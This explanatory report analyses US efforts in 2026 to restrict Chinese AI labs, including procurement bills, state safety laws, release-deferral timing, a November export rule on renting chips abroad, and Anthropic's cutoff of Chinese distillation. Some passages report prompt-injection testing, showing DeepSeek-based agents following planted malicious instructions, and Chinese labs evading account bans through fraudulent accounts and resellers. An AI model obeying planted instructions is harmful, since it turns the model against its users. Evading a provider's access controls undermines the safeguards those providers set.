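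Without that clause, a supplier could briefly retrain Qwen, rename it and sell it to the Pentagon. But the clause would also cover products from American companies that build on Chinese models. In March 2026 the maker of Cursor, an American coding tool, acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Under section 1651 the Pentagon would probably have to treat Composer 2 as Chinese.

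Officials would find some derivatives much easier to identify than others. If a company has only compressed Kimi or trained it a little further, the resulting weights will closely resemble the original's. If the company has trained a new model on Kimi's answers, the new model's weights may not resemble Kimi's at all, and the Pentagon would have to rely on the company's records. The meaning of "substantially" is also open to dispute.

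The China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October, would extend a ban to the whole federal government. It would bar agencies from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on those models, and require them to remove any they already have. The White House budget office would have 60 days to write the rules, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

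| Measure | Whom it would bind | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Anyone supplying the lab with controlled US items | Covers Z.ai since January 2025; no sign of Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot |
| Treasury sanctions | Americans who do business with the lab | Threatened in July 2026 |
| Supply-chain rule | US hosts, websites and sellers | Considered; no rule issued |
| Liability for hosts | US companies that host Chinese models | Considered in 2025; not signed |
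| Official advisory | Nobody | Considered; apparently not issued |
| Section 1651 | The Pentagon and its suppliers | In the Senate bill; not law in mid-October 2026 |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies and their software suppliers | Introduced on 1 October 2026 |

The procurement bills would mainly burden American companies. Moonshot has little federal business to lose, but an American software company that built its product on Kimi would have to rebuild it or give up its government customers. Zhou suggests that companies serving federal agencies, defence contractors or regulated industries may rely less on Chinese models as a result. Having fewer American customers would reduce Moonshot's licence income and its standing with developers. That might influence its business strategy over several years, but it gives Moonshot no reason to delay publishing its next model by a month.

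### Whether US safety laws cover foreign labs

California and New York have safety laws for frontier developers that are not limited to American companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 and was amended to closely follow California's law, covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It could therefore apply to a Beijing lab whose model New Yorkers use.

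The thresholds exclude most outside labs for now. Moonshot's Kimi K2 used about 3% of its parameters for each token. If K3 uses the same share, about 90 billion parameters, it would reach the American state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations only after training on roughly 190 trillion tokens, 12 times as many as K2. It would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 after 19 trillion. Kimi K3 may therefore count as a model with systemic risk in the EU but not be covered by the state laws.

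Both states also reserve their most demanding duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Alibaba's revenue is far above that figure, while Z.ai's was far below it in 2025. A developer above the threshold has to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model at release, and notify the state of serious incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Neither state requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, so the laws would not delay a release even if Alibaba complied fully.

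Three federal proposals would go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would also let a regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in the newsletter Transformer. None is law, and it is unclear how far they would apply to a foreign lab that only publishes weights.

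Wider definitions would solve only part of the problem. Suppose Congress required approval for every advanced model that Americans can obtain, and Moonshot published K4 from Beijing without seeking it. The regulator could forbid Amazon to host K4 and fine an American bank for using it. But the weights would still be public, and Moonshot would have no American property for the regulator to seize.

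### The case for restriction and the industry's reply

One worry among people who want restrictions is that Americans will rely on Chinese models that are insecure or biased. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, it found that agents built on them were 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their material. Restrictions on hosting and procurement would address this worry directly by reducing American use of Chinese models.

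The other worry is that criminals and hostile states will use open models to attack Americans. Procurement rules do nothing to prevent this, and hosting rules do little, because an attacker can rent computers in another country. K3's success in the simulated network attack is a good reason to strengthen defences, but it gives little support for barring the Department of Agriculture from using Kimi.

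Just Security published a fairly moderate case for action, which rejects both a ban and inaction. It recommends that the government gather evidence to help agencies and businesses manage the risks, and also act directly to weaken China's AI developers. The evidence differs from model to model, so a blanket rule would treat Chinese models with different weaknesses alike. CAISI found that publicly known hijacking attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2, although they had been a serious weakness of DeepSeek's models.

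Much of the American technology industry opposes restrictions. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and more than 20 other companies published a letter saying that "premature restrictions" on open-weight models would "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". Su (2026) welcomed the letter in *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had not signed it.

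The signatories have commercial reasons for their view. Nvidia sells chips to those who run open models, and Microsoft earns money by hosting them. OpenAI and Anthropic, which did not sign, are no more disinterested, since they sell closed models that compete with cheap open ones. The letter's argument that limits would drive innovation overseas is stronger against limits on American open models than against limits on Chinese ones, since Moonshot is already overseas. However, a developer who loses Kimi and has no good American substitute may well be worse off.

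The Manhattan Institute proposes to create that substitute. American labs want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate on security. Under the plan, they would get it only if they regularly published capable open-weight models after independent tests. This might draw customers away from Qwen and Kimi without a ban. But it would also add to the number of capable models that can't be recalled, and the tests would have to be good enough to justify releasing them.

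### How much of the lead a wait would use up

If an outside lab publishes a model equal to the leading labs' best L days after they released it, and the leading labs then decide to hold each model back for d more days, their public lead falls to L − d days. If d is greater than L, the outside lab releases a model of that capability first.

Estimates of L vary a good deal. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a public closed model first had the same score as an open model on a general index to when the open model's weights came out. By this measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

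Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that the best open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. In a separate analysis, it puts the average lag for Chinese models since 2023 at seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. CAISI found in April that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

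For a review that looks for hacking ability, open models' lag in hacking is more relevant than their general lag. In July AISI estimated the hacking lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, reached a similar figure, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. In December AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro did about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June. K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, so the lag was about five months.

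| Estimate | L | Lead after a 30-day wait | Lead after a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 64 days | 34 days | None; the outside lab is 26 days ahead |
| Kimi K3, general ability | 95 days | 65 days | 5 days |
| Best open models since January 2026, general ability | about 120 days | 90 days | 30 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking | about 150 days | 120 days | 60 days |
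| GLM-5.3, hacking | about 195 days | 165 days | 105 days |
| Chinese models since 2023, general ability | about 210 days | 180 days | 120 days |

Even on the shortest of these estimates, the leaders could wait 30 days and stay ahead. A 90-day wait is much riskier commercially because it would erase their lead over K3.1 Pro in general ability, though they would still be at least two months ahead in hacking.

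The calculation treats L as fixed, but L varies. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because Moonshot had published nothing better in the meantime. A deferral hurts the leading labs most if an outside lab releases a strong model while their own models are under review.

L also measures the time between releases, not between the dates when models are finished. *GLM-5.3*, from the open-model newsletter Interconnects, estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Suppose Anthropic holds a finished model for 60 days, and Moonshot holds an equal one for only 10 days and publishes it 64 days after Anthropic's release. Moonshot then finished its model 114 days after Anthropic did, so its technical lag is nearly twice its public one. The leading labs may already spend part of those 60 days on safety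 tests. If a government review runs alongside these tests, it adds less than 30 days to the wait.

Delays from repeated release waits do not necessarily accumulate. If a company holds every model for 30 days but keeps developing the next one, each release comes 30 days late and the lead shrinks by 30 days in total. But in November Amodei proposed a legally required wait before using a new model to build its successor, which could slow every generation of models and cause the delays to accumulate.

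A delay could also slow Chinese labs, for the reason the AI Futures Project gives, in which case the lead would fall by less than d. Those labs may also choose to wait. If the leaders held back a model for 30 days and Z.ai held back its weights for 14, the lead would fall by only 16 days.

For security, the public lead may matter less than how long defenders have a capability before attackers can get it without safeguards. Suppose L is 150 days, the government tests a model for 30 days, trusted partners such as hospitals and banks then get it for another 30, and the public gets it on day 60. The public lead falls from 150 days to 90, but the partners still have 120 days to find and fix flaws in their systems before an equally capable open model appears.

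The leaders' wait also does not bring forward the release of Moonshot's model, though it could delay it. The wait mainly hurts American companies, which lose sales, and ordinary users and defenders outside the partner group, who get the better model later. If the wait is longer than L, those defenders will first encounter the new capability in an open model that attackers can use at the same time, perhaps very cheaply. In AISI's July tests, one attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

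## The November 2026 US rule on chips rented abroad

Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has limited how much computing power on American chips Chinese companies can rent abroad. Unlike most of the restrictions on Kimi and Qwen that Washington has considered, chip controls can affect a lab before it has a model to publish. Within a week of the rule taking effect, press reports linked it to delays at Z.ai and Moonshot. The link is plausible, but the evidence so far comes from unnamed insiders.

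### How US law follows a chip

US export law applies to items in the United States and to American-made items wherever they go. Under the foreign direct product rule, it also applies to an item that a foreign company makes abroad if the item is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. The rule dates from 1959 but got little attention until 2020, when BIS used it to stop foreign factories from making chips for Huawei.

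Nvidia designs its H100 chip in California, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes it in Taiwan with American software and machines. The chip can then go to a server maker and on to a data centre in Malaysia without entering the United States. US law still applies at every step. Sending the chip from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", and giving it a new user or a new use within the same country is an "in-country transfer". Either can require a licence from BIS.

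The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first imposed broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The 2023 version measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A data centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold.

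Because the controls apply to Chinese companies abroad, a Chinese lab could not avoid the licence requirement by having the chips delivered to its subsidiary in Malaysia.

A Malaysian data centre company might have no office or money in the United States, so BIS would have trouble collecting a fine from it. But the company will want to buy Nvidia's next chips, and BIS can stop Nvidia from selling them. Most of the agency's power abroad comes from this dependence on future supplies.

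### Renting instead of buying

Chinese labs could still use the chips if someone else owned them. A lab in Beijing could rent H100s in Malaysia, send its training data there over the internet and download the finished weights. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that remote use is not an export, and that advice also applied to rented computing capacity, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

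Chinese labs made good use of chips abroad. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill in 2025 to close this gap by extending export controls to remote access, and the House has passed it, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The administration issued its rule before the Senate acted, during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In the week before the rule, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce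 Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed.

This dispute may explain an unusual statement in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

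### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds section 744.24 to the US export regulations. It requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a data centre that the supplier knows will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain foreign companies. Under US export law, a supplier "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, so it cannot avoid the requirement by choosing not to ask.

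The foreign companies are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Those countries include China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, and US export law counts Hong Kong as part of China. It doesn't matter where the customer signs the contract. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba counts as Chinese because Alibaba is headquartered in Hangzhou. A company might escape the test by moving its headquarters, as the AI agent developer Manus did when it moved from China to Singapore in 2025. But suppliers also have to check for Chinese ownership and control, and a lab with most of its researchers in Beijing would find it hard to move them.

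A volume is significant if its chips total more than 12 million TPP. The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of "linked" ones, so operators cannot avoid it by splitting a cluster between two buildings. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the most detailed of the law firms' summaries, data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

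The licence requirement also applies when a data centre later changes its customers. If a Malaysian operator buys chips for local banks and two years later rents them to Moonshot, the change of use is a transfer and needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in the original sale. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also has no minimum share of American content, so a controlled US chip built into a foreign server is still covered.

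BIS reviews applications to rent above the limit case by case rather than banning such rentals outright. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. This exemption helps Chinese shopping and social media companies, but it could be hard to enforce, since chips used for recommendations can be switched to training language models when demand is low.

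Data centres that already rented out more than the limit to such companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one face "future export restrictions". BIS threatens to restrict the operator's future purchases because it has little to license in the rental itself. When a Chinese customer logs in to a chip that has been in Malaysia for a year, nobody ships anything.

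The rule therefore does not treat the rental itself as an export, although in June the Commerce Department had treated remote use of Anthropic's models as an export. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier deployments contestable, which matters to operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice.

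A separate part of the rule requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final user is. BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high in these countries, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports (monthly, according to Stan). The exemption applies only to this part of the rule, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still have to observe the limit on Chinese customers.

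Finally, the rule formally repeals most of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme, which BIS had never enforced. The scheme included a control on the weights of the most capable closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would also have covered some weights that foreign companies trained abroad, on the theory that a model is a product of the American technology in the chips. The control excluded published weights, so it would not have stopped Moonshot from releasing Kimi. But it was the only US export rule written specifically for AI models, and its repeal leaves the government with general powers, such as those behind the letter it sent to Anthropic.

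### What 12 million TPP can train

The limit is easier to judge when converted into chips and training time. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. (Nvidia advertises twice that speed by assuming that the chip can skip half the calculations because they involve zeros, a shortcut that TPP does not count.) The TPP is the same with 8-bit numbers, because the chip does twice as many operations at half the bit length.

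An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so about 758 of them, or about 95 servers with eight each, reach the limit of 12 million. Nvidia's newer B200 does about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a TPP of 36,000, so about 333 of them reach the limit. Cornelißen reports similar figures of about 750 H100s or 330 B200s.

At full speed, 758 H100s would do 758 × 989 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. In real training runs, chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, and 40% of full speed, or 3 × 10^17 operations per second, is a good result. At that rate, a training run would take 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 13 months, to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. Newer chips would not shorten the run much, because the lab would have to rent fewer of them.

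| Training run | Operations | Time at the BIS limit | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | about 4 months | about 1,070 |
| EU systemic-risk threshold | 10^25 | about 13 months | about 3,250 |
| Threshold in California's SB 53 | 10^26 | about 10.5 years | about 32,500 |

All the figures assume 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of full speed. A lab that trains mostly with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did for V3, could in theory halve the times, though the real gain is usually smaller.

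DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for China. That cluster was 2.7 times the new limit. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Blackwell processors, which amount to more than ten times the limit. A Chinese lab that stays below the limit can still train a model like V3 in a few months, but it cannot train a much larger one before competitors have moved on.

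The table understates the burden in one respect, because it covers only a successful final training run. Labs also use computing power for experiments, failed runs, later training that teaches a model to reason or act as an agent, and serving customers. The rule is meant to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, and all these uses may have to fit under the same limit.

In other respects the limit is looser than it looks. A lab could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators and use one cluster for experiments, another to generate training data and a third to serve customers. It could not easily combine the clusters for one large training run, because connecting them would probably make them "linked". Section 744.24 also appears not to cover chips rented inside the United States, since it deals with exports and with transfers in foreign countries. Chinese labs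 might hesitate to use those chips, because US authorities could cut off their access at any time.

Law firms also describe the limit slightly differently. Wiley Rein writes of computing power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies". If all the Chinese customers in a data centre share one allowance, the rule is much stricter than if each has its own. Morrison Foerster expects industry to comment on both the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

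### The reported delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese labs as under pressure from both the rule and American AI companies' crackdown on distillation. Reuters reported much the same on 26 November, in a story that The Business Times ran as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Most later coverage is based on these two reports, which rely on unnamed insiders. Neither Z.ai nor Moonshot is known to have announced a delay itself.

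These insiders say Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but now aims for the end of the year. They think the new rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), a press summary, reports that the model has 3 trillion parameters and attributes the delay so far to the blocks on distillation.

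The dates support that attribution. The rule took effect on 19 November, when a model due that month should have been nearly finished, and it gives data centres until February to license the services they already provide. The rule can hardly have caused the first delay, from November to the end of the year. The second delay is a forecast. Ordinary engineering problems could also explain why a very large model is late, and a company that misses its date has some incentive to blame the US government.

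Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major models, and it expects this to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Cornelißen calculates that Kimi K4 would then arrive in mid-2027. Moonshot might still publish other models before that. It released the weights of K3.1 Pro less than four months after announcing K3, and it could continue to improve K3 with fewer chips than a completely new model needs.

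The News International also reports that Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia Blackwell processors in an Indonesian data centre. It does not name a source or give a reason. If a Blackwell chip rents for about $4 an hour, $150 million would pay for about 4,300 chips for a year, nearly 13 times the new limit. A contract that large would now need a licence, and Indonesia is one of the five countries with the additional licence requirement. The rule is therefore a likely reason for the cancellation, but the summary does not show whether Moonshot withdrew before or after BIS published the rule.

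Nvidia has also reportedly reacted, halting server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a 26 November headline in The News International. Those are four of the five countries that now need licences. Nvidia may only be waiting until it knows which customers qualify for the exemption, so the halt could be short. If it lasts, it will affect many customers who have nothing to do with China.

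The halted shipments are the most direct of these effects. Better evidence on Chinese models should come after 17 February, when existing rentals above the limit start to need a licence. If BIS refuses most applications and operators obey, the labs will have to move their work to other chips or do less of it.

### Whether slower training can replace a release deferral

The November rule makes it harder to finish a model, but it does not require a lab to test the model, show it to a government or delay its release. Z.ai released GLM-5.4, an interim model with 750 billion parameters, in the week after the rule took effect, and the rule gave US officials no say in that release.

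The rule also applies regardless of what a model can do. A lab that needs 3,000 H100s to train a harmless translation model faces the same licence requirement as one that trains a model to find software flaws. More efficient methods can also let a lab train a more dangerous model below the limit, and DeepSeek's V3 has already shown that efficiency gains can be large.

BIS could in principle make safety part of its case-by-case review. For example, it could license 3,000 chips for Moonshot on condition that the company gives CAISI each new model 30 days before publishing the weights. The chip control would then work much like a release deferral. The United States has attached other kinds of conditions to chip licences for the Gulf, but the November rule contains no safety condition of this kind, and its stated aims are to protect national security and foreign policy interests. Moonshot might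 also refuse the condition, or accept it and then publish early. It would already have the weights by then, so BIS could only cut off chips for the next model.

The rule can help American companies defer releases without losing their lead. A 90-day deferral would have erased the leading labs' 64-day lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro in general ability. If the loss of rented chips had delayed K3.1 Pro by another 90 days, the lead would have been 154 days, and the labs could have waited 90 days and still been 64 days ahead. The US labs would still have to choose to use the time for testing, and the rule would do nothing to get the Chinese model tested.

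A shortage of chips could also affect how Chinese labs release their models. Selling access to a model from data centres outside China uses computing power that now counts towards the limit. A lab that publishes its weights can let other companies run the model instead. An American host that runs Kimi for its own customers is not supplying computing power to Moonshot, so the rule should not apply to it. A lab short of chips may therefore have another reason to publish its weights, the kind of release that regulators find hardest to control.

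### Chinese chips and smuggled chips

Chinese labs that lose rented Nvidia chips can turn to Huawei. On paper, roughly a thousand of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors match the limit of 12 million TPP, but labs have found them harder to use for training than for running finished models. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips, met persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia. Huawei has since brought out newer chips, but US and allied controls limit how many it can make by keeping the best chip-making machines out of China.

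The foreign direct product rule covers many of Huawei's chips too. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using certain Ascend chips could violate US export controls, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without the required licence. The legal argument is strong, and the warning may deter a data centre in Malaysia from buying Ascend chips. But it has no visible effect on a Beijing lab that uses them in China, where BIS cannot inspect anything and the lab may have no American supplier left to lose.

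The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have advanced chips made abroad. In 2024 investigators found that Huawei's AI chips contained processors another Chinese company had ordered from TSMC. Foreign chip factories already had to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer was a controlled data centre chip. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule leaves them fewer ways to overcome this presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent is based.

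Smuggling is another way around the limits. Smugglers usually give false information about who will use the chips, often through a company set up in a country that could import them without a licence. The limit of 758 H100s equals 95 servers, a small share of the shipments through a trading centre such as Singapore. The new licences for five countries are aimed at this kind of diversion.

The Megaspeed case shows how hard it is to tell smuggling from legal renting. Megaspeed openly and legally served Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, while investigators suspected that some of its chips had gone to China. According to ABC News, the Commerce and Justice departments said that the investigation began in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Singapore has also investigated possible false declarations about servers sent through its territory to Malaysia.

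If BIS enforces the rule strictly, honest operators will turn Chinese customers away and some of the demand will move to smugglers. That would still slow the labs, because smuggled chips are expensive and come without Nvidia's support, and an illegal cluster is hard to keep running at the size a large model needs. Several Senate bills would go further. One proposal would have the Commerce Department track chips so that it can tell when they leave where they are supposed to be.

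### Sales to China and Beijing's response

The Trump administration loosened controls on direct chip sales to China in January 2026, before it restricted rentals in November. President Trump had announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip there, and AMD its MI325X, in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. The bureau now decides licence applications for such chips case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them.

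The January policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is within both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800, the same as the H100, and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The B200 exceeds both. BIS also requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before export, but the test confirms what the chips can do and does not assess the safety of models trained on them. No later change to the policy appears to be public, so a Chinese company can apply to buy H200s, but an application for the newer Blackwell chips has no real prospect of success.

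The two policies are less contradictory than they seem, because sales give Chinese labs chips one generation behind, while rentals gave them the newest ones. The cancelled contract in Indonesia, for example, was for Blackwell processors. But the policies still conflict. A lab that can no longer rent H100s in Malaysia may get a licence to buy H200s, which have faster memory, for a data centre in China, where US officials are far less able to check how it uses them.

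Beijing's response to the American chips has been mixed. Customs officers reportedly stopped H200s at the border in January 2026, and the government then reportedly approved a first batch for a few large companies. In 2025 it had questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in an earlier chip made for China, discouraged companies from buying another, and reportedly told data centres with state funding to use domestic chips. Officials apparently want enough foreign chips to keep Chinese labs competitive, but not so many that Huawei loses its customers. If so, the November rule has some benefit for Beijing, because it gives Chinese labs another reason to make Huawei's chips work.

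China is not known to have taken any countermeasure specifically against the rule by early December, but it has the means to do so. In October 2025 it announced a close copy of the foreign direct product rule, which would have required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence to trade many goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals important in electronics and magnets. Beijing suspended the measure the following month as part of a trade truce with Washington.

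The truce may also affect how strictly BIS applies the rule. The administration halted other technology measures in February, but it issued this rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping again. When reporters asked about the delay in restricting Megaspeed, Trump suggested that Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China. A case-by-case licence policy would let officials relax the limit quietly if the two governments reached a wider deal.

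### Objections from cloud companies and host countries

Cloud companies have to do most of the compliance work. An operator must find out who ultimately owns each customer, add up the computing power that all relevant customers use across linked sites, and do both again whenever customers change. A reseller may not want to reveal its clients. Large American companies have legal departments for this, but a small operator in Thailand may decide it is safer to refuse every customer with a Chinese connection.

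The 90-day period creates a more immediate problem. An operator may have built a data centre around a long contract with a Chinese customer and borrowed against the expected rent. If BIS refuses a licence, the operator must break the contract or risk losing access to new chips. Nvidia and others in the industry have argued for years that such restrictions drive foreign customers to Huawei. That argument is weaker than usual here because Huawei has trouble making enough chips even for China, but it would strengthen if Huawei's output grew.

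Governments in the five countries have reason to object to the exemption for American companies. Microsoft can bring chips into Malaysia for its own data centre without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one and wait. BIS can answer that American companies are easier for it to supervise and punish, but the exemption still gives American cloud companies an advantage in markets where governments want to build up a local industry.

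The deeper complaint is about sovereignty, because a Malaysian company that rents computing power to a Chinese one needs US permission even if the deal is legal in both countries. BIS has no right to inspect the data centre without Malaysia's consent, so the United States has instead threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, stricter chip licensing and the listing of companies involved. Malaysia made some concessions before the rule. In July 2025 it began requiring permits to export or transship advanced American AI chips, which gives its officials a chance to stop diversion.

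Protests against export rules can succeed. BIS abandoned the Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme in May 2025 after objections from industry and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster. The November rule affects far fewer countries, and members of both parties in Congress want tighter controls, so its opponents have a harder case. They may have more success asking for smaller changes, such as a higher limit, a separate allowance for each customer or more time for existing contracts. Any of these changes would also give Chinese labs more computing power for their next models.

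## US companies that cut off Chinese labs' access to their models

Chinese labs also depend on the outputs of American models, which many of them use for distillation. This gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google leverage that no regulator has, because they can refuse to serve a lab anywhere in the world without a new law or a court order.

### How a lab comes to depend on a rival's model

To distil a model, engineers send a strong "teacher" model many tasks, save its answers and train a weaker "student" to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable, because the student can learn the steps towards an answer as well as the answer.

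DeepSeek showed in its January 2025 paper on R1 how much a model can gain from training on a stronger model's outputs. It trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1. The model solved 72.6% of the problems from a hard American school mathematics competition. When DeepSeek trained a Qwen model of the same size by trial and error instead, it solved 47%. But DeepSeek warned that pushing past the current frontier may still take stronger base models and more trial-and-error training.

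A lab that relies on distillation has to collect new answers whenever a rival releases a better model. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that MiniMax, the Shanghai developer of Talkie, was collecting answers from Anthropic's Claude models when a new version came out. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to it.

Claude runs on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. Anthropic can close an account, ask for identification or withhold part of an answer, whether the customer is in Beijing or Singapore. It can also act while a lab is still training a model on Claude's outputs. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the resulting model, which gave it information about an unreleased Chinese model that the EU's AI Office could only have requested by letter. Anthropic would lose this source of information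 if it cut off access completely.

### Anthropic's ban and its counts

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, citing "legal, regulatory, and security risks", according to the security news site The Hacker News (2026). In September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China or other countries where it does not offer Claude. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

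Chinese labs continued to use Claude through fake accounts and resellers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three of them of generating more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and Claude's reply, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June it told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks (Uren 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*).

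Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), accused seven Chinese labs and gave counts for five. The daily averages below are calculated from its figures.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
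| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The counts total about 190 million. Alibaba's was by far the largest, but DeepSeek's daily average was more than half of Alibaba's. The other two labs were SenseTime and MiniMax.

These figures measure how much the labs used Claude, not how much training data they got. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as coming from Kimi or DeepSeek. Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to tidy up material it had already collected.

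The counts also suggest that closing accounts was not enough to keep the labs out. Anthropic found 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek in its February investigation and 80 times as many in two weeks of July. Better detection may explain part of the increase. But when Anthropic banned one large group of accounts Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

### The October safeguards

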